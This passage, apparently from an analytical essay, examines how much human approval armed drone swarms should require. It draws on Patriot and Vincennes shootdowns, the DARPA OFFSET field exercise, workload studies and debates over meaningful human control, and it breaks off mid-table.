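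Central Command's account and Hawley's differ on what the radar had detected. Hawley's deserves weight because he assessed both shootdowns for the Army and his team read the inquiry documents (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*). If he is right, the standby setting was an improvised approval step that failed because the officer's order had a different effect in the software than the officer intended. A swarm could have the same problem if an operator took "arm" to mean "prepare" but the command permitted the software to fire.

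*Automation Architecture*, often cited on these shootdowns, gets some facts wrong. It dates the war to 2004, places both shootdowns under management by exception, and gives operators about 15 seconds to veto the computer's solution. A veto fits Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown but not the British account of the Tornado shootdown, and the operators who fired on the Tornado had about a minute. The 15-second figure may be right for ballistic missiles, but neither published official account confirms it.

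#### Rare threats among many friendly aircraft

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of major combat, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles in the same period. The two mistaken shootdowns amounted to about one per 20,000 sorties, but they made up two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units, or 18%. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even rare classification errors can make up a large share of the apparent threats.

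An operator can reduce that share only by noticing something the computer has missed, and Patriot operators had become worse at this. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) describes an Army briefing that found 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to track other air traffic. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, along with better identification equipment and links between air defence systems, but accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system.

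### The case for automatic defence

If twenty attack drones arrive at once and each leaves eight seconds for a decision, an operator can answer only the first request in time. A commander could assign twenty operators, but most of them would have nothing to do until the attack came. Hawley criticises Patriot but writes that defence against large numbers of ballistic missiles clearly requires a high level of automation. He also warns that operators who trust the system too little can be overwhelmed.

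Holding fire can also kill people. Bode and Watts describe how the crew of the American frigate *Stark* observed an Iraqi jet for an hour in 1987, and the ship's captain decided not to engage it. The jet fired two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The Navy then loosened its rules on when ships could fire, and the *Vincennes* was operating under those rules when it shot down the Iranian airliner a year later.

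After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force, which controls Patriot operations, began requiring its specific approval for each Patriot shot, even in self-defence. Hawley considers this impractical against ballistic missiles, because there is often too little time to get approval, and writes that it effectively removed Patriot from combat. Iraq launched no more missiles, so the rule was never tested.

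People do not reliably catch mistakes under attack, which weakens the case for human approval. In December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two American fighters in the Red Sea and hit one, whose crew ejected. An earlier volley of Houthi drones and cruise missiles had added to the strain on crews, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the Navy's investigation found that the ship's commanding officer had low situational awareness and that the team could not help restore it. Investigators judged the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found no contributing mechanical failure, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

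These cases show that human approval is weak protection when the operator has lost track of the situation. They don't show that software would have done better, and they leave out the friendly aircraft that operators recognised and spared. In 1988, the frigate *Sides* had the same radar data as the *Vincennes*, but its captain held fire because the airliner was not behaving like a combat aircraft.

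#### What American policy allows against drones

In 2021, the Pentagon's office for countering small drones said that policy still required a human in the decision to engage. The Defense Department's general rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, was already somewhat looser, calling for "appropriate levels of human judgment" without requiring approval of every shot. It also allowed supervised weapons that automatically defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or mass attacks. A 2023 revision extended this to weapons defending deployed unmanned vehicles, if an operator supervises the weapons and the targets are equipment.

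A new organisation, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, took over the counter-drone office's role in 2025. No public rule specific to counter-drone weapons appears to have replaced the 2021 position.

Some people who want stricter laws accept an exception for urgent defence. ARI proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision but excludes time-critical defensive systems. This exclusion would keep the minimum from delaying urgent responses, but it would also exempt many of the decisions that people find hardest to make well. A five-second minimum would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew already had about a minute to decide.

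### Operators who cannot judge what they approve

Bode and Watts argue that air defence shows where this kind of automation leads. Over several decades, armed forces have delegated more and more tasks to machines, and operators have moved from active control to passive supervision. Their remaining role is "minimal but impossibly complex". They usually have little to do, but may suddenly have to understand a confusing situation and correct the computer within seconds or minutes.

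Bode and Watts call the resulting human control meaningless in two senses. The systems are too fast and complex for operators to deliberate properly, and human control has come to mean less over time as armed forces have grown used to such limited control. The second claim rests partly on their catalogue of 28 air defence systems. They worry that existing practice will set the standard for future weapons while diplomats are still debating what it should be.

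They propose three conditions for control in a specific targeting decision:

- The operator understands how the system selects targets and where it tends to go wrong.
- The operator knows enough about the surrounding situation.
- The operator can question the system's judgement and does not simply trust it.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado worked under none of these conditions. Tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but Hawley found that operator training did not cover this. The battery had no direct link to headquarters or the wider air picture, and the Army's Patriot culture discouraged doubt. So although the crew had about a minute to decide, they approved the shot without being able to judge it.

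The Iranian case shows a different weakness. According to Iran's account, the operator asked superiors for permission to fire but could not get through because of jamming or heavy network traffic, and fired anyway. Requiring approval from superiors did not protect the airliner, because the operator could still fire when no answer came.

#### Replies to Bode and Watts

Better automation, however, might have prevented some of these disasters. The *Vincennes* crew reported the airliner as descending, as an attacker might, while Aegis correctly showed it climbing. Aegis had also changed the airliner's track number without the captain knowing, and had given the old number to another aircraft. Bode and Watts are right that "human error" is an incomplete explanation when a display makes the error more likely. But the Navy later redesigned the displays to remove obvious sources of error, so at least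 part of the problem could be fixed without giving operators a larger role.

Their evidence also comes mainly from disasters, so it shows that human control can fail badly, but not how often it does or whether less automated defences would do better overall. In 2003, Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths.

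*Machine Failing* (2024) points to another cause of military accidents, the way armed forces buy and develop software. It discusses a Patriot battery that failed to stop an Iraqi missile in 1991 because long continuous operation had made the software's timing less precise. The missile killed 28 American soldiers. Better software development could prevent such failures whatever the operator's role. In the Tornado case, however, both explanations apply, because developers left a known classification problem in place and operators didn't know to look for it.

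Hawley agrees with much of Bode and Watts's diagnosis. American rules have long required "positive human control" of such systems, and in his experience people think little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" meets this requirement. He still supports automated defence if crews learn from experience when to trust it and train on difficult cases. Bode and Watts think such training is necessary but will not solve the problem.

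The Army has partly followed Hawley's advice. It added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught operators how to check the system's classifications. But in 2017 he reported that training was not substantially longer, that soldiers still left the job before becoming truly proficient, and that similar errors still occurred in tests. His remedy may work, but an armed force that relies on it for a swarm would need to change how it trains and assigns people as well as its displays.

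### Destroying a radar that tracks the swarm

Suppose the drones are flying near a border when a radar on the other side begins to track them. One drone carries a missile that homes in on radars, and the software proposes firing it. The strike is arguably defensive, because the radar could guide a missile towards the swarm. But tracking an aircraft is not an attack. Air traffic controllers do it routinely, and a neighbouring country has good reason to watch drones near its border.

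An American pilot faced a similar decision in Iraq in March 2003, two days after the Tornado shootdown. Bertuccelli (2004), in a course presentation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes how a Patriot radar "illuminated" an F-16, whose pilot fired a missile and destroyed the radar. The pilot had mistaken the Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired in self-defence, much as the Patriot crew had done with the Tornado. Nobody was hurt.

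The danger to the pilot's life was a reason to act quickly, and it doesn't apply to the drones. If they are protecting nobody, waiting for approval risks only equipment. They could also turn away or drop behind a ridge without permission while the operator considers the strike. If the radar's missiles averaged 800 metres a second from 20 kilometres away, the drones would still have 25 seconds after a launch to get out of sight.

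The case for a quick strike is stronger in a war, when the swarm is protecting people who cannot move out of range. A commander could then approve attacks on particular enemy radars before the mission. Permission to destroy any radar that tracks the swarm would be much broader, and would let an enemy choose the swarm's targets by switching on a radar beside a hospital. Two opposing swarms with this broader permission might also start firing as soon as each detected the other's radar, before anyone on either side had decided to fight.

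The 2023 revision of the American directive might allow an automatic strike on a radar to protect deployed drones, because a radar is equipment. But people often work beside radars, and the drones' sensors may not be able to detect those people. An operator should have to approve the strike unless a commander has already approved that particular target, while evasion can remain automatic.

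## Approving plans and limits instead of single actions

A commander who approves an attack on a particular radar before a mission decides hours before the shot. Designers can also have the operator make many of a swarm's other decisions earlier, or combine several into one. The operator then decides less often, but each decision covers more, including events that haven't happened yet.

### Approving a tactic

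A "play", as in team sports, is a named pattern of action that the whole team already knows. *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots* (2016) describes two main ways for one person to command a squad of robots, which are calling plays from a playbook and giving the robots tasks in sequence. An operator can also call a play and then give one robot a different task if circumstances require it.

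Williamson, Taranta and colleagues (2023), in *Command and Control of a Large Scale Swarm Using Natural Human Interfaces*, describe an interface of this kind, which one of the two teams in DARPA's OFFSET programme used in the field. It works in four steps:

1. The operator draws a symbol on a map, and the software replaces it with the icon of a tactic, such as an overhead scan.
2. The operator fills in details such as the altitude and the number of drones, and can drag the icon elsewhere or scribble over it to erase it.
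3. When the operator selects "Execute Now", a server breaks the tactic into simple commands, such as moving to a location.
4. The robots bid for these commands, and the icon changes colour to show whether the tactic is in progress, has succeeded or has failed.

The operator still decides what the swarm does, where, when and with how many vehicles. The robots work out which of them will do it.

A play can go wrong because it doesn't quite suit the situation. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, people who herded a swarm with a helper robot wanted to be able to take over manually in awkward cases, such as when the swarm split or the helper turned too tightly. Manual control helps with one robot, but the operator has less attention for the others while using it.

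The name of a play can also hide part of what the operator is approving. Williamson and colleagues list a tactic called "Secure Artifact", which sends a ground robot to secure an object, and the operator enters how many robots should provide covering fire. The exercise only simulated combat, but with an armed swarm, entering that number could amount to approving the use of force without any separate prompt about when to shoot.

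### The OFFSET field exercise of November 2021

The other OFFSET team, led by the defence company Raytheon BBN, tested this kind of control on the largest scale. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report on the team's last exercise, at an army training town at Fort Campbell, and conclude that one person can supervise such a swarm.

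The vehicles were small commercial models that cost about $750 to $3,900 each. The swarms had up to 139 drones and 44 ground robots, plus up to 100 simulated vehicles that the commander controlled in the same way. The commander stood in a room out of sight of the vehicles and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a tabletop model of the town. The commander could turn, enlarge and move the model with hand controllers, and point at a vehicle to see its battery level, radio connection and current task. Panels on either side listed the tactics under way and the known hazards.

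Before each shift, the team prepared a mission plan with several phases. The commander started a phase by triggering a signal in the plan, then ordered further tactics, such as surveying the outside of a building, as information came in. The commander could name the vehicles for a tactic or leave the choice to a central program, the dispatcher, which picked nearby vehicles with the right equipment.

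People and software shared responsibility for deconfliction. The mission plan kept the first surveys in separate regions. For some tactics, the dispatcher prevented conflicts between assignments, and for others the vehicles exchanged positions and kept themselves apart. Each vehicle planned its own route and tried to find a way round anything that blocked it. If it stayed stuck, the commander could "nudge" it a set distance, after which it planned again. The commander therefore approved phases and tactics, but not individual routes or avoidance manoeuvres.

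Printed tags, similar to barcodes, stood in for civilians, enemy fighters, explosives and other objects. When a vehicle's camera read a tag, the software looked up its number in a table and triggered the vehicle's assigned response. Vehicles and some of the tags could disable each other by Bluetooth. Adams and colleagues do not describe a step where a commander approved each engagement, and they did not compare approval rules. Commanders did order some attacks as tactics, such as sending five drones against a target that took several vehicles to disable.

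#### The commanders' workload

The algorithm estimated the commander's workload from body sensors every five seconds. It classed 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates as overload, which is about half an hour in 17 hours. Adams and colleagues give this share as 3.2%, though the division comes to 3.1%.

The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, while the commander struggled to get orders through to 30 simulated vehicles. The team had restarted the system with these vehicles because the radio network kept failing. The size of the swarm had little to do with the overload.

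The shift with the most overload was on the day invited visitors watched. In the first 35 minutes, the commander deployed 74 real vehicles, and 16% of the workload estimates showed overload, compared with about 5% in the rest of the shift. Commanders usually gave blocked vehicles time to free themselves, but with visitors watching, this one issued orders sooner to get the swarm moving. The extra orders probably added to the workload, but the commander also reported high stress, which can raise the estimates by raising the heart rate.

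The exercise came closest to per-action approval when commanders had to choose individual vehicles themselves. They did this on one occasion because the dispatcher had been assigning both real and simulated drones, and launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety crew. The commanders found the task tedious and error-prone, and said it left no attention for higher-level tasks. In interviews afterwards, one described feeling "red lined" when he had to keep choosing vehicles himself.

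Running the mission plan took little effort, though one commander found the start of a mission tense because a single wrong signal could have serious consequences. He also said there was no real way to amend the plan during the mission. When new threats appeared, the commanders ordered new tactics.

#### What limits the result

Both commanders belonged to the team that developed the system. They had been on the project for four years and used the interface for three to eight hours a week. Other team members changed batteries, watched for accidents, ran the dispatcher, and sometimes told the commander which tactics to order.

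The figure of 100 vehicles also needs qualifying. On the visitors' day, one commander deployed 103 different vehicles over two hours, but some were simulated. On the final shift, the team set out 140 real vehicles, but two commanders shared the work.

Adams and colleagues could not measure the commander's visual workload because the headset had no eye tracker, so they estimated it from a model of one person supervising one aircraft. This is a serious gap in the workload estimates because the commander's job is largely visual.

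The tags made recognition much easier than it would be in a war, where fighters may look like civilians. Adams and colleagues accept that a system with more recognition errors might increase the commander's workload. The exercise is good evidence that a trained person can move a large swarm around a town by approving plans and tactics, but weak evidence about whether that person could also judge what the swarm should attack.

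### Limits on area, time, target and number

A tactic specifies what the swarm should do, and limits specify which actions it may take to do it. The software checks each action beforehand and takes it only if it satisfies all of the commander's limits. Otherwise, it refers the action to the commander or drops it.

| Limit | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Only north of the river | People move into the area after the commander sets it |
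| Time | Until 14:30 | The situation changes sooner, or the permission runs out during an attack |
| Target type | Unmanned aircraft approaching faster than 30 metres a second | A harmless aircraft fits the description |
| Number of engagements | At most four interceptors | An enemy uses up the four with cheap decoys |

The commander still decides how wide each limit is, when to change it and what happens when the swarm reaches it. Software can check the area, time and number fairly reliably, as long as its positioning works. The target type is harder to check because it depends on recognition, which failed in the Patriot shootdowns. The other limits can contain such a failure. For example, a limit of four interceptors stops the swarm after four shots even if the software misidentifies every aircraft as an attacker.

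Limits work better if someone who can see the situation can change them. Williamson and colleagues describe an interface in which a person in the field, wearing an augmented-reality headset, could mark no-go zones for the operator at the rear. These limits covered only area. An armed swarm would also need the other three kinds of limit, whatever their legal standing.

### Grouping requests and asking only about some of them

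An armed force that wants a person to decide at the time of the action can still cut the number of requests by grouping them. In the earlier example, ten drones detected a threat together every two minutes, and nine of the ten answers came too late. If the software combined the ten requests into one, and the operator took eight seconds to answer it instead of six seconds for each separate request, all ten drones would have their answer in time. Utilisation would fall from 0.5 to about 0.07.

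The operator still decides whether to respond and how, but for the whole group at once, so a single approval can include a case that differs from the rest. If the software misidentifies one detection in fifty, and the errors are independent, a group of ten contains at least one error 18% of the time. The display therefore has to make a differing case easy to see, and the operator has to be able to remove it from the group.

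Software can also leave every decision to the operator and only suggest which to make first. Lim, Choi and Yang (2019), in *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment*, had 30 volunteers supervise six simulated drones and decide, for each strike, whether to fire or abort. A new version of the display tracked the operator's gaze, pointed out the drone that needed attention first, and used colour to show which drones were running out of time. Volunteers still made every decision, and their results improved slightly. They completed 97.3% of their tasks with the new display, compared with 95.4% without it, and got 90.4% right, compared with 88.4%.

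Advice of this kind may also make operators more confident. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), operators who received suggestions about what to do next believed they could manage 7.54 drones on average, compared with 6.83 without them. These figures are the operators' own estimates, not measured fan-out.

#### Asking only above a risk threshold

The software can also score each proposed action for risk and ask the operator to approve only those above a threshold. With a similar interface, described in *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (2022), the operator had to focus on a particular robot only when a critical task came up. The operator still decides the risky cases, and someone has to define beforehand what counts as risky.

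A threshold for requesting approval can miss serious actions and flag harmless ones. Suppose a swarm proposes 300 defensive actions an hour, of which 15 are serious, and the software flags 90% of the serious ones and 5% of the others. The operator gets about 28 requests an hour, which is an easy load, but half of them are harmless, which may teach the operator to say yes. One or two serious actions also go ahead each hour without approval.

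Using the software's own confidence as the threshold would also hide confident mistakes, the kind that most need a person's attention. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested an interface that explained a drone's decision in detail only when the drone's confidence was low. In one video, a drone reported mist that wasn't there, but its confidence was high, so viewers saw only a short notice. Just two of seven people with drone experience spotted the mistake. The researchers had scripted the error, so the test doesn't measure how common such mistakes are.

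### The effort of supervising without approving

Operators still have to follow what the swarm is doing when they no longer receive approval requests. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang showed people videos, each about 90 seconds long, in which four drones searched an area and explained changes in their behaviour, such as flying lower because of mist. The viewers did not have to approve any actions. After watching one video each, 78 online workers rated their workload.

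| What the drones explained | Median workload |
|---|---|
| One event, wrongly identified | 66.0 |
| One event, correctly identified | 72.5 |
| Two events, both correct | 74.0 |
| Two events, one wrong, with detailed explanations | 84.5 |
| Two events, one wrong, with short explanations | 86.0 |

Workload rose with the number of events, but that was probably not the only cause. Two correct events were hardly more work than one. Ratings rose sharply when viewers also had to look back and forth between the map and the drones' video to check a claim. Each row covers different people, so small differences between rows mean little.

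Longer explanations did not help people follow events. When two things happened at once, 64% of the online workers understood both with short explanations, compared with 48% with detailed ones. The explanations also seemed to encourage automation bias. Five of the seven experienced viewers accepted a drone's incorrect report that it had found a person when it was tracking an object.

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, also studied people who only monitored autonomous ground and air vehicles. People reported higher workload when they found the situation more demanding. Both measures came from questionnaires, so they may partly reflect the same impression. Adding touch signals to the visual display improved people's rated awareness without increasing their workload, which suggests that some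 of the effort comes from the display.

The US Air Force has the same worry about its uncrewed wingmen, drones that will fly alongside a fighter under its pilot's direction. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* that Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, warned in December 2026 that "we risk drowning people in the data". The Air Force has ordered two designs and wants at least 500 of the aircraft by 2032. The number each pilot will direct is unclear, but past proposals range from three to eight.

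Cropsey was giving his judgement, not a trial result, and he was talking about information rather than approval requests. He wants pilots to face simple, intuitive decisions, including about what to shoot, which would require software to leave out most of what the sensors detect. A pilot who approved a shot would then be relying on the software to have kept the details that mattered.

### Shifting authority as workload changes

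Designers can let the rule change with the operator's workload during a mission. The system estimates workload, and when the estimate crosses a threshold, it takes over some decisions until the operator has time for them again. Hussein and Abbass distinguish three versions by who makes the switch. In an adaptable system, the operator makes it, which adds a task when they are already overloaded. An adaptive system leaves the switch to the software, which then controls how much authority it has. A mixed-initiative system combines the two, for example by letting the software switch only when time is very short.

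Some evidence suggests that this can work. Adams and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Heard and others in which a system chose its level of autonomy based on live workload estimates, and people performed better overall. But the participants were supervising one simulated aircraft, not a swarm.

The OFFSET results show how hard it would be to choose the trigger for an adaptive system. At 10:43 on the visitors' day, the algorithm's workload estimate averaged 60.6, just above the overload threshold of 60. The commander's own rating at that moment was 39, the second lowest of the shift. A system using the algorithm's estimate would have taken decisions away from the commander, while one using the commander's ratings would not have.

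In combat, the timing of the switch could be a bigger problem than the measurement. An operator is most likely to be overloaded during an attack, when decisions about force also come up. If overload transferred those decisions to the software, an enemy could trigger the transfer by sending enough decoys. It would be safer for the software to take over only route changes and collision avoidance, leaving the operator more time for decisions about weapons.

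The system could also give an overloaded operator fewer drones, but this may not bring relief right away. Hunt and colleagues found that perceived workload tended to stay raised after small cuts in swarm size, but not after larger ones. They suggest that designers could use a large change to "shock" operators out of the leftover workload, but ratings of short clips are weak evidence for this.

The operator has to know that the switch has happened, whatever triggered it. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* asks who sets the thresholds and whether operators can see, contest or stop a switch at any time. An operator who misses a switch may wait for a request that will never come, or assume that the software is still handling a task it has just handed back.

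### Recent trials of plan approval

Two recent experiments tested the effect of having a person check the software's plan. In one, reported in *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote plans for three simulated drones searching a disaster area. Ten operators flew 100 missions in which they had to confirm the plan and could correct it, and 100 in which the first plan ran without confirmation. The success rate was 94% with confirmation and 62% without it. Confirmation added an average of 76 seconds per mission.

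Half of the failures without confirmation happened because drones flew into dangerous winds, which appeared only after the first minute and in unpredictable places. Much of the benefit of confirmation therefore probably came from operators correcting the plan when they learned of the wind, rather than from their reading of the original plan.

The workload results are unclear because the paper's table and text disagree. In the results table, operators rated their workload at 28.3 when they confirmed plans and 42.8 when they did not. The text reverses these figures and describes the increase to 42.8 as a small drawback of involving a person. If the table is right, operators found approving a plan less demanding than watching an unapproved one go wrong. This is possible because the questionnaire also asks about frustration and success.

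The second experiment, reported in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios*, also used a language model as the planner, but for 40 simulated robots. The system prompted the operator for confirmation or guidance when particular events occurred. Volunteers interacted with the swarm 77% less than when they planned by hand. Their workload was also lower, but the paper gives the reduction as 49% in one passage and 11.5% in another. Without the human check, the plan-quality score fell from 9.8 to 5.9 out of 10, and the number of finished tasks from 97.6 to 57.4.

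Even with this system, one operator made 140 inputs in an 11-minute mission, about one every five seconds, most often to identify or verify what the robots had seen. Neither experiment compared per-action approval with plan approval, but both suggest that having a human check plans is worth the effort, at least when a language model writes the plans.

### When the facts change after approval

The most serious objection to broad approval is that it can cover situations the approver never imagined. Suppose the swarm in the valley is protecting a convoy with the same interceptors as before. At 14:00 the commander approves the four limits in the table above. Until 14:30, the swarm may fire up to four interceptors north of the river at unmanned aircraft that approach faster than 30 metres a second without a friendly signal.

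At 14:10 two attack drones approach together at 50 metres a second. This again leaves eight seconds, enough for an operator to approve only one shot. Under the advance approval, the swarm shoots down both drones, as the commander intended.

At 14:15 a hospital beyond the valley starts sending blood by drone because smoke has closed the road. The delivery drone flies towards the convoy at 35 metres a second and sends no signal that the swarm recognises as friendly. It falls within every limit the commander approved for an attack, so the swarm destroys it. By approving those limits, the commander approved the shot without having considered delivery drones.

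Tighter limits might not have helped. If the approval had lasted only 15 minutes, it would have expired at 14:15, and without news from the hospital the commander would probably have renewed it. A limit of two interceptors would have made the swarm request approval before the third shot, but the same would have been true if a third attack drone had come at 14:10.

A better rule would require the swarm to request approval whenever the commander has at least ten seconds to decide. The delivery drone is slower than the attackers, so it takes 20 seconds to get from one kilometre away to 300 metres. An interceptor needs six of those seconds, which leaves 14 for a decision. Under this rule, the swarm would still have fired at the two attackers automatically, but it would have requested approval before firing at the delivery drone. The commander might then have noticed that the drone was alone,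 slower than the others and coming from the direction of the hospital.

This rule has weaknesses too. Fourteen seconds gives the commander little time to decide, and even a minute was not enough to save the Tornado. Someone must also decide what the swarm should do if the commander doesn't answer. If it holds its fire, an enemy who learns the rule can send slower drones.

The commander also needs a way to withdraw the approval. If the hospital had called at 14:14, somebody would have had to realise that the call mattered to the swarm and change the limits within a minute. That would be impossible with a mission plan that nobody can amend, like the one in the OFFSET exercise. The order would also have to reach the drones. During OFFSET's network problems, the commander's picture was sometimes at least 30 seconds out of date. If an enemy jams the link completely, a withdrawal can't get through,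 but an approval with a time limit still expires.

Per-action approval might not have saved the delivery drone either, because a commander who had heard nothing from the hospital could still have approved the shot. Asking the operator again helps when they can learn something new before the action and have time to use it. How long an advance approval should last therefore depends on how quickly the facts can change and how quickly the commander would hear about the changes. Half an hour may be reasonable over open sea, where few unexpected aircraft appear, but far too long over a valley that people are trying to leave.

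## Whether frequent approval gives meaningful human control

Under the widest approval rule, the operator in the valley gets 40 requests a minute, which leaves 1.5 seconds to answer each one, compared with six seconds in the earlier example. An operator who answered them all would have approved everything the swarm did. Whether the operator would also have controlled the swarm depends on what control requires, on which campaigners, philosophers and human-factors researchers differ somewhat.

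### What makes control meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" comes from a British group that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, Article 36 (2016). Its paper *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control* rests on two claims. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. And someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have control in any substantive sense. The paper then proposes four elements of control:

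- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the context
- timely human judgement and action, with the possibility of timely intervention
- accountability to a certain standard

An operator who receives 40 requests a minute has 1.5 seconds for each. Nobody can work out in that time where a drone is, what surrounds it and whether the proposed action fits the commander's purpose. Even if the software is reliable and a log records who approved what, the operator cannot take in the information or exercise the judgement that meaningful control requires. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, add that designers should build for the people who will use a system in practice, not for an ideal user in a laboratory.

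Article 36, the group that coined the phrase "meaningful human control", asks for human judgement over each attack, and accepts that one attack may include several shots at several targets. It does not ask for approval of route changes. It worries mainly that armed forces will define "attack" so broadly that one decision covers a whole operation, because control weakens as a weapon operates over a larger area or for longer. It would therefore object to a single approval for a day's fighting, and also to an operator approving every shot without looking.

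In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) start from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. The paper turns this into two conditions for a system made up of people and machines.

Their tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people. Whether a system meets it depends on what the system would do if the facts were different. They give the example of software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but did so by detecting snow in the background. It tracked the wrong thing, and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

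The same test works for an operator's approval of a shot at an attack drone. If the operator would have pressed the same button after the same 1.5 seconds had the aircraft been a hospital's delivery drone, the operator adds nothing to tracking. The swarm might still respond to the commander's reasons if its software could tell the two aircraft apart, but it would do so just as well without the operator.

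The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be able to understand what it does and see that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. That person could be a commander who never sees an approval request. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore reject the view that someone must always decide shortly before each attack. They doubt, however, that commanders meet the condition today. A general would have to know the weapon's accuracy, how well it can follow the law in that place, whether an enemy could tamper with it and how quickly the staff could switch it off. This kind of control doesn't make an action right, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon has control of it and is to blame for using it.

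Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025) argue in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* that control is meaningful only if people have enough cognitive resources to exercise it and the machines behave predictably enough. A person who controls a system in real time needs an accurate picture of the current situation, including its ethical and legal aspects. By this standard, the operator who receives 40 requests a minute does not have meaningful control.

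Van Diggelen and colleagues accept two solutions. A team can share the work if its members also share what they know, or people can make decisions beforehand, which may be the only option for a large swarm. Deciding beforehand requires what they call anticipatory awareness, the ability to imagine the morally important situations that might come up. In their example, someone plans a drone's route to avoid sacred buildings, but the drone meets an unexpected funeral procession, and people may lose control.

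In a valley full of people fleeing a fire, too much could be happening for an operator to approve actions in real time, and events could be too unpredictable for instructions given in advance. On this account, nobody would then have meaningful control over a large armed swarm, whichever method it used. The commander would have to use fewer drones or send them unarmed.

A NATO research team developed a list of six dimensions that shows some of the difference between taking part and having control. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, describe them as freedom of choice, the ability to change the system's behaviour, time to decide, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. Requiring more approvals gives the operator more chances to change what the swarm does, but it improves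 none of the other five dimensions and reduces the time for each decision. Diplomats at the United Nations have discussed this problem as "nominal human control", in which an armed force includes people mainly to satisfy a policy.

### The argument against approving everything

These accounts support an argument against requiring approval for every action of a large swarm:

1. A person controls an action by approving it only if they have the time and information to judge it.
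2. Each additional request takes time from the others.
3. People with too many requests approve them without judging.
4. Requiring approval for everything therefore weakens control over the actions that matter most.

The argument that frequent approval does not give meaningful human control applies only when requests come faster than operators can judge them. An operator who approves every move of three slow survey drones may judge each move well.

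At the usual limit of 70% utilisation, an operator has 42 seconds of each minute for requests. That allows 8.4 seconds per request if only the five defensive requests need approval, but only about one second if all 40 do.

An operator could protect the defensive requests by answering them first, but would have to at least glance at every request to find them, which takes time. If the software sorts the requests reliably instead, the armed force could use the same sorting to decide which ones need approval at all.

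Whether approving every action weakens control over the serious ones depends on how much worse operators judge when they hurry. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose that 2% of the swarm's proposals are wrong, which makes six wrong defensive proposals and 42 other wrong proposals an hour. Suppose also that an operator catches 80% of the wrong proposals when taking six seconds over each, and 20% when taking 1.5 seconds.

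| Wrong proposals caught per hour | Approving everything | Approving defence only |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive, out of 6 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Other, out of 42 | 8.4 | 0 |
| Total, out of 48 | 9.6 | 4.8 |

Under the wide rule, where the operator approves every action, the operator catches twice as many mistakes overall as under the narrow rule, but only a quarter as many mistaken defensive actions. The wide rule prevents 8.4 more routine mistakes an hour and lets through 3.6 more defensive ones. It is therefore better only if a mistaken defensive action is less than about 2.3 times as bad as a mistaken route change or avoidance manoeuvre. Few people would accept that ratio for shooting down a crewed aircraft, though they might for wasting a decoy. If hurried operators judged as well as unhurried ones, the wide rule would catch as many mistaken defensive actions as the narrow one, and most of the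 other mistakes too.

### Whether overloaded operators stop judging

The evidence that people under load approve without judging is suggestive, but most of it concerns trust in machines, not the number of requests.

Dunlap's operators come closest to the situation in the valley, because they directed several armed drones and came to accept plans automatically. But they did so at higher levels of automation, and may have accepted the plans because they were usually right. In a 2004 review of automation bias, Cummings argued that people tend not to look for contrary information once a computer has offered a solution, and that time pressure can make this worse. The argument depends on this effect, but a review of aviation systems can't show how strong it would be at 40 requests a minute.

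A more recent study, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), measured how often people defer to a machine in a simulated decision to kill. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each image for enemies or for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random. It had told participants that it could be wrong, and the experimenters had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

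| | In person, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
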